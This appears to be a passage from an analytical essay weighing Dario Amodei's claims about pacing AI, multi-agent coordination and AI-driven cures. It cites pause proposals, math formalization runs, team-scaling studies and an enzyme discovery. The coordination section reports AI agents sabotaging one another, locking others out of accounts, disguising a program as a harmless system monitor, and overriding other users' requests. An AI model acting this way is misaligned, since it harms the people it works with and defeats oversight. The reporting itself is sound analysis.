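In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He allowed only for "a slight moderation". He said denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build more carefully.

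Anthropic moved first, on 4 June, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier, and Scientific American reported that skeptics could read such announcements as a business strategy to attract attention while the company kept competing.

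In September Amodei himself wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, citing the faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive or scheme to any significant degree. Studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models give researchers something worth studying with the extra time.

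His plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Amodei had changed his doctrine. He had changed about half of it. In January he had seen no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but he later hoped for a delay of a year or two, which is substantial for someone who thinks powerful AI may be one to three years away. In November, though, he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

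His November essay proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader limits on the pace of development. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much.

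Repeated waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by less than their length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Wait after training each new model | Delay to superintelligence in the model |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
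| 60 days | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Any such forecast of progress involves a lot of guesswork, and Amodei's other proposals might add more time. Still, 126 days is about a third of the shorter delay he hoped for, and the voluntary wait gains a tenth of it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the November essay. Häggström himself wants the car to stop. If, as he supposes, it took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits.

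Others think Amodei is asking for too much. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote for National Review that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably to the September essay, but that did not commit either of them to a legal speed limit.

Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is at least as contentious as his timetable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, the United States could not do it alone, however carefully its companies behaved. Lifland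 would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, which is fairly close to what Amodei proposes now.

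## Whether many AI agents can coordinate at superhuman speed

In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that each copy of a model would think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and that the copies would work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". In New Delhi he combined the two claims and said, in CNBC-TV18's transcript, that the agents "can coordinate at superhuman speed". This is a stronger claim than the essay's, because a group of very fast thinkers can still be slow at working together.

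Amodei could answer that the new claim follows from the old ones. If copies collaborate as people do but think 50 times faster, an hour's meeting takes them little more than a minute. That argument works only if the copies collaborate as well as people do and if groups spend most of their time thinking and talking. Faster thinking does not shorten the wait for a computer to finish a test or for a customer to reply.

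### How a team of agents works

Teams vary, but a run that Anthropic published in November 2026 had most of the usual parts. A thousand copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the arrangement:

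1. The researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers.
2. They told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them.
3. The helpers worked in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished.
4. Each agent submitted its proofs to a shared main version of the project, where a grading program checked them.

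Anthropic had learned the value of a shared record from an earlier failure. It wrote that the dozens of agents it first set to work on the theorem "quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively". The project recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones or ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had their own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

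Anthropic also ran into hardware limits. When it put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It therefore gave each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine.

Copies of a model have some advantages over human colleagues. Their messages arrive immediately, and they do not need rest. They also have the same skills, so a lead does not have to learn who is good at what, and any copy can take over another's task.

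AI agents also tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

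This makes copies poor at checking one another. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss it only once in a thousand cases, but three who share a blind spot may still miss it 10 percent of the time.

Copies also lack lasting memory, so when a session ends, an agent loses whatever it learned but didn't write down. A team of agents therefore depends on the database for its project plan, which a human team could usually reconstruct by talking if it were lost.

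### Two limits on a team's size

The number of possible links between people, or agents, rises much faster than the size of the group. Among *n* agents there are

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, so a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, use this formula and point out that it counts the possible relationships, not the messages that agents actually send. Their title refers to Fred Brooks's classic book on software projects, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

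The usual remedy is to have every agent report to one lead, which cuts the links among 10,000 agents to 9,999. But if each helper sent the lead one message an hour, the lead would receive nearly three every second. Wu and colleagues found that a team with a central coordinator matched the quality and cost of other designs but took longer to finish. Large teams therefore need smaller groups, each with its own lead, or shared files that agents can read without asking each other.

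Amdahl's law, the rule Amodei used to explain why AI-written code had sped up Anthropic's work so little, sets another limit. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* agents split the rest perfectly, the team finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Adding agents can't speed up the work by more than a factor of 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If that share is 10 percent, the limit is tenfold, and a team of 100 agents already comes close to it.

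| Agents | Possible links | Maximum speed-up with 10% sequential work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.9 times |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10.0 times |

The tenfold limit is relative to a single agent. If one agent does the job 20 times as fast as a person, a team of agents at the limit would be 200 times as fast as that person. But a team of people could also approach a tenfold gain over one of its members, so the agents would be only 20 times as fast as a human team, entirely because each agent is faster. To coordinate better than people, the agents would have to waste less time than people do or find a way to do the sequential part in parallel.

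FormaTheoria, a system that turns published proofs into a form a computer can check, gives some idea of how much dependencies between tasks can limit the speedup from adding agents. Its team is based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Han Yangmei's September 2026 report in China Science Daily, one of the system's targets required a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of statements, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, no number of agents could finish more than 30,298 ÷ 458 ≈ 66 times as fast as one.

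The team measured a 4.2-fold gain from working in parallel. The gain was far below 66 partly because the system avoided conflicts by making changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project.

When mathematicians already know the proof, though, agents can write down all the intermediate statements at the start, so one agent can use a statement while another is still proving it. This is much harder in new research, where nobody knows in advance which intermediate statements are true.

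### The largest projects

The best evidence for Amodei's claim comes from mathematics, where large teams of agents finished several famous projects between August and October 2026.

| Project | Agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Chose the problem |
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the computer check | Chose the problem, moved agents onto it, passed ideas between groups |
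| Fermat's Last Theorem, August (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | One researcher gave occasional instructions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeat (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Supplied the list of statements and 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | Dozens | 24 days | Wrote the initial plan and directed the agents |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then formalized the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

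Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. This is probably an upper bound for the group that found the proof, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. Executives said the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at its public prices for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate.

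OpenAI also reported that the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents sent them all, each sent an average of about 270, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote roughly 70 pages of other text between messages. Even if every message had gone between a different pair of agents, only about 5 percent of the 50 million possible pairs would have communicated. So the agents seem to have worked mostly alone and occasionally compared notes. That is a sensible way to avoid the first limit, and human scientists do much the same, though over months.

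Within each group the agents coordinated by themselves, but people made some of the most important decisions about how to assign thousands of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and gave the agents that solution to build on. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

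The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged in a statement quoted by Scientific American that rumors of their method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used a model to finish the work with a single prompt. OpenAI says it had heard only a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

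The dispute somewhat affects what the result shows about coordination. If a hint told the agents which method to try, they had much less to search through, and the 88 hours are weaker evidence of how quickly a team can search for a method on its own. The agents would still have had to turn the hint into a complete proof in under four days, which very few human groups could do.

About 100 agents solved the Euler problem, a major open problem, in roughly 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1 percent of the upper bound for Navier–Stokes. The problems differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that 100 agents could have solved both. But OpenAI's account includes no attempt at Navier–Stokes with a smaller team, so nobody can tell how much the other 9,900 agents added.

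#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the agents in Anthropic's August project had to translate a known argument into Lean rather than find a new one. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave them only occasional mathematical guidance, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

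Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Both remarks are fair, since the agents contributed no new idea about the theorem but did in 11 days what specialists had expected to take years, mostly by working faster.

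The November repeat comes closer to showing what a larger team adds. Without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them, a thousand agents finished about nine times as fast as the dozens had in August and used a third as many tokens. As a group, they therefore wrote about three times as many tokens per hour. Roughly a factor of three in the speedup came from this faster writing, and another factor of three came from needing less text.

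Much of the saving in text probably came from the better model and the 47 lemmas that the researchers carried over from August. The remaining gain, about threefold, could come from the much larger team, but it is small for at least ten times as many agents. Many of them must have spent long periods waiting for Lean, a task or one another, unless the newer model wrote more slowly. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", and it was not meant to measure the effect of team size.

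#### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. All finite groups are built from simple groups, whose classification is probably the longest proof people have ever written. About 100 mathematicians published it in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, 43.1 million lines long, which Axiom's staff and dozens of agents had produced in 24 days.

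Human teams had managed only parts of this. A team of 15 took six years to formalize one of its major theorems, Feit–Thompson. FormaTheoria formalized that theorem and three others in about seven months.

Of the three famous results, this one involved the most human work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and includes the blueprint the agents were given at the start. The project also found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems and used a different argument to avoid it. People and agents worked together at a speed that neither could have reached alone, but Amodei's definition describes agents that coordinate among themselves.

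All of these groups worked far faster than any human group has on comparable problems, and in mathematics that is already a large part of what Amodei claimed. The projects don't show whether the speed came from good coordination or from fast individual agents that seldom needed to coordinate.

### Experiments with and without teams

To separate the two, researchers have to give the same task to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this in 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

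- independent agents whose answers a program simply joins together
- agents that report to a lead
- agents that debate as equals
- agents that have a lead and can also talk directly to one another

Every arrangement got the same total budget for computing. The table shows the range of results across the four kinds of team.

| Work | Team's success rate compared with one agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 81 percent higher |
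| Finding information on the web | 35 percent lower to 9 percent higher |
| Common office tasks | 11 percent lower to 6 percent higher |
| Command-line computer tasks | 19 percent lower to 2 percent higher |
| Fixing faults in software | 2 to 15 percent lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39 to 70 percent lower |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another searches the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to split. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time. The job was too small to divide, and the team used up its budget on messages about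 it.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the success rate once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks. If that pattern persisted, teams would become less useful as models improved. But the finding comes from a statistical model that accounts for only 37 percent of the variation in results, and the best AI models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were already old by late 2026.

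The equal budgets limit what the study can show about Amodei's claim. They are the right choice for a company that wants the most from its money, but a country of geniuses would have a whole data center, and its owner might gladly pay for ten times the computing to get an answer in a fifth of the time. Kim and colleagues measured how often teams succeeded, not how quickly they finished.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents more widely, from 1 to 32, and had them build web applications such as an online shop. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, although the application was the same and an ideal team would use no more tokens in total than one agent. They treat eight as the most efficient size because the tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, but the figures are better evidence of overhead at every size than of an ideal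 number of agents. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications or how long they took to build.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They compared agents that had a shared folder and no assigned roles with agents that worked separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems that are very hard for models, a team succeeded as often as a group of separate agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Success was still rare, at no more than about 8 percent of the tasks.

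Park and colleagues also asked agents to write the smallest program that could accurately recognize handwritten digits. A team of four agents produced one of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution. When one agent on the team found a way to save space, the others could adopt it at once and look for the next one.

This is coordination in a fuller sense than in most of the other studies, because the team reached results that separate attempts did not. Park and colleagues found that the advantage could disappear when the agents had too little computing power or no clear measure of progress. File size is a very clear measure of progress.

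### Where teams go wrong

In one of its August 2026 experiments, which had no such measure, Anthropic asked groups of agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some groups chose their own organization, some received fixed roles, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. How the groups were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed suited to human players, who could hardly make sense of the controls.

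As groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their code changes into the common version. With 80 agents, each of these models opened roughly 900 merge requests but completed few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

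The progress from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 suggests that better training can fix at least the mechanics of collaboration. The game was still not good, though, and eighty agents can merge all their code on time without a shared idea of what would make it fun.

Another experiment tested whether agents tell one another what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were known only to individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 percent. Human groups are known for the same failure, so Amodei's description of agents collaborating "in the same way humans would" may well apply here, though he presumably wasn't referring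 to this weakness.

Speed made congestion worse in an experiment where AI agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to agree on turns, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. People in the same position would also have caused a queue, but it could not have been as large.

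The agents in most of these studies shared a goal, but in the economy many agents will work for different people. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues simulated four everyday cases of this kind, including a group food order and a shared budget, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

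Simple rules helped. A team leader and clear priorities improved the shared budgets, and many food orders that had failed succeeded once the researchers required agents to read their messages before ordering. Human organizations have accumulated thousands of such rules, and agents could probably adopt many of them quickly. It is less clear who would design the rules for 10,000 agents doing something no organization has done before.

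In the most alarming case, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. One locked others out of their accounts, and another disguised its program as a harmless system monitor. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs eventually ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

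### Why checkable work suits teams

In a Lean project, the computer does much of the work that managers do in a human organization. Each statement specifies exactly what must be proved, so two agents can work on neighboring parts without discussing them. The checker rejects every faulty proof, so nobody has to decide whether to trust a colleague. A list of proved and unproved statements shows everyone what has been done and what remains.

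The checker also stops errors from spreading. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work the agents' mistakes caused. By this measure, teams of independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, while teams whose lead checked the results multiplied them 4.4 times. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the larger figures mostly reflect wasted effort. Lean is a far stricter checker than any lead agent, and it does not have the agents' blind spots.

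Some work outside mathematics has similar advantages. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. An extra agent judged whether each finding was real and new. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that searched separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison is uneven because the team could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay within the core parts of the code. In those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Searching for flaws is one of the easiest kinds of work to share because an agent that misses one doesn't disrupt the others' work.

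A team can't use a proof checker to find out whether it is proving the right things. In late November 2026, Brilliant, a company that makes design tools, set agents to work in public on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. About 20 hours in, 117 agents had proved 457 lemmas that Lean accepted. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, explains why these lemmas don't show that an answer is any closer. Several proven barriers rule out whole families of methods for this problem, and a team can go on proving correct but useless lemmas indefinitely.

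### A test on open-ended work

Testing whether Amodei's claim holds more widely would require timing teams of agents on work that no computer can grade. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer, discusses the AI Village, a long-running project whose setting would suit such a test. Its agents share a goal and have their own computers, memory files, email and a group chat. A controlled version could give the same project, such as planning a city's response to a flood or designing a school course and its materials, to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

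Experienced human teams should do the same project with the same tools. Agents working separately should attempt it too, and the best of their attempts should be compared with the group's to show what the group gains by communicating. Judges should set a standard in advance and assess the work without knowing who produced it. The main result would be the time each team took to meet that standard. The organizers should also change the requirements halfway through, because human organizations spend much of their time adjusting to such changes, and a team that had only divided up the work at the start would struggle.

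If a hundred agents met the standard much sooner than ten, and a thousand much sooner than a hundred, they would be coordinating well. If adding agents beyond around ten saved no more time, a data center full of agents could still do many projects at once, but it would not finish any single project much sooner than a small team could.

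## Whether it could cure diseases that have long been incurable

Antibiotics already cure leprosy and tuberculosis, which have troubled people for millennia, though tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Amodei's promise in New Delhi was about diseases that doctors cannot cure anywhere. He argues for it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he forecasts a "compressed 21st century".

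### From one discovery a year to ten

Amodei builds the forecast in four steps:

1. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, and these few discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines.
2. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people several times. Amodei takes this as a sign that skill matters more than random search.
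3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Other scientists failed to support promising ideas, and successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have been scarcer than money.
4. Most of them do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

He concludes that sufficiently clever scientists could make hundreds of such discoveries by connecting what biologists already know. He guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

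The second step may have another explanation, because a scientist with one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and the best students, which all help with the next. The main example for the third step is CRISPR, but Amodei, like Thomas Wolf, dates the discovery of its immune function about 20 years too early. An important clue came only in 2005, when researchers found that DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Even a brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had far too few virus sequences to search.

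The first step leaves up to half of all progress to ordinary work. Suppose major discoveries account for exactly half and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves simply add up, progress runs at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times the old rate. Ten years then bring 55 years of progress, just inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100. But if a discovery helps nobody until the ordinary work is finished, Amdahl's law applies again:

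1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Ten years would then bring only 18 years' worth of progress. The second calculation is probably more accurate for cures. Scientists published the CRISPR editing method in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in late 2023. Amodei expects AI to speed up the follow-up work too, because his "virtual biologist" would both design and run experiments. His forecast holds only if that work speeds up nearly as much as discovery does.

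Amodei says tenfold rather than a hundredfold because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments take a certain time however clever the experimenter is. A century of progress in one year would require animal studies and expensive new equipment to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This follows from the same reasoning, since researchers can run any number of experiments side by side. If one round takes 18 months, it can't be finished in a year, but six rounds fit into nine years, and each could include thousands of experiments.

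### The list of cures

| Area | Forecast | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving bacteria, such as drug-resistant strains in hospitals |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down 95 percent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most of it by screening embryos, and possibly cures for most living patients | Conditions that affect cells throughout the body |
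| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain |
| Diabetes, heart disease, autoimmune disease and others | Better treatment | Not specified |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Uncertainty, since nobody might know within ten years |

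Amodei also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. He warns that he used no rigorous method to draw up the list and expects to be wrong about the details. On an aggressive timetable, he thought all of it could happen between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote.

One can check the cancer figure against the trend he cites, a fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year. A century at that pace leaves 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent of today's rate, a reduction of 87 percent. Fifty years gives 64 percent. To reach 95 percent takes

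ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148 years

so the forecast needs more than the full century that Amodei wants to compress. The trend also covers only deaths, while he predicts the same drop in new cases.

The lifespan forecast has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, especially in childhood. Saving infants from diphtheria provides very little evidence about whether an 80-year-old can live to 150. His forecast for infectious disease is much better supported, because vaccines and drugs already prevent or cure many infections and the same methods often work on new ones.

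### The enzyme system that Claude found

In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a biology research group to see whether AI could speed up discovery in the way the essay describes. It announced an early result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, which adds up to roughly ten working years for one person. They found a system of genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

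The agents were surveying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template and that biologists use as tools. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why such a survey might suit AI. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features that researchers choose beforehand, so it misses unusual features nobody thought to look for. A human expert would notice them but cannot read billions of sequences.

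The survey covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. While reading the raw DNA, one agent noticed that a stretch beside one enzyme kept repeating, and called it "spectacular". Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of an enzyme that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats of about 200 DNA letters each.

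Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. When a virus carrying it infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats appeared as separate short RNA molecules, so the virus apparently uses them, though nobody knows what for. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats provides guides that lead an enzyme to its target, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that ART's RNAs may direct its enzyme too. No experiment has shown ART editing a gene. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, still considered the work a major advance because the AI had done most of it alone.

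Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery". In October Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how new it was. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre told CNN his own unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not demonstrate that it had. He finds it more plausible that people and existing knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

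Anthropic had written in the announcement that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". It did not answer CNN's request for comment. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings because Mestre has not published his.

If Mestre found the pattern first, Anthropic loses its claim to priority, but the agents could still have found it independently, which would be equally good evidence of their ability. The evidence would be weaker if his analyses had reached the model or if Anthropic's scientists had steered it. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out to CNN that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers such systems very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Anthropic's staff did choose this family of enzymes, and knowing where to search is part of a discovery. But the agents apparently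 selected on their own what was odd enough to report, which is more initiative than they showed on the famous mathematics problems.

The history of CRISPR gives a rough timescale for ART. After biologists first saw CRISPR's repeats in 1987, it took 20 years to prove what the repeats do and 36 years to produce the first medicine. ART is now at the stage CRISPR was at in 1987. At ten times that pace, biologists would know what ART does by September 2028, and if it proved as useful as CRISPR, patients would have a medicine based on it by the spring of 2030. Very few odd patterns in DNA lead to medicines, so the 2028 date is the fairer test.

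### From laboratory models to people

Most of AI's recent discoveries have come in fields where results can be checked quickly, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design*. In medicine, checking is slow and early results are often misleading. Researchers choose drugs by their effects on cells in a dish and on animals, but many drugs that work in these tests do nothing for people.

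In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and his colleagues described "Eroom's law" (Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backward). They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemistry, genome sequencing and computing had become far more efficient. Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small improvement in how well a laboratory model predicts human results can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

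A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose researchers score *N* candidates with a laboratory model and take the highest scorer into human trials. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and a drug's true value in people, where 0 means the model is useless and 1 means it is perfect. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's expected true value is *r* times the expected highest score among the *N* candidates. The table gives this expected true value in standard deviations above the average candidate.

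| Candidates scored | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than scoring ten times as many candidates. If a country of geniuses only designed more molecules, each extra million would soon add very little.

Amodei replies that AI would also build cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict more accurately what happens in people. Such models are the most likely source of a large gain. However, scientists can confirm that a model predicts human results only by comparing its predictions with those results, and new results arrive only as fast as trials produce them. Drug companies have decades of results to learn from, but nearly all of those for Alzheimer's disease come from failed trials.

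### Drugs that AI has designed

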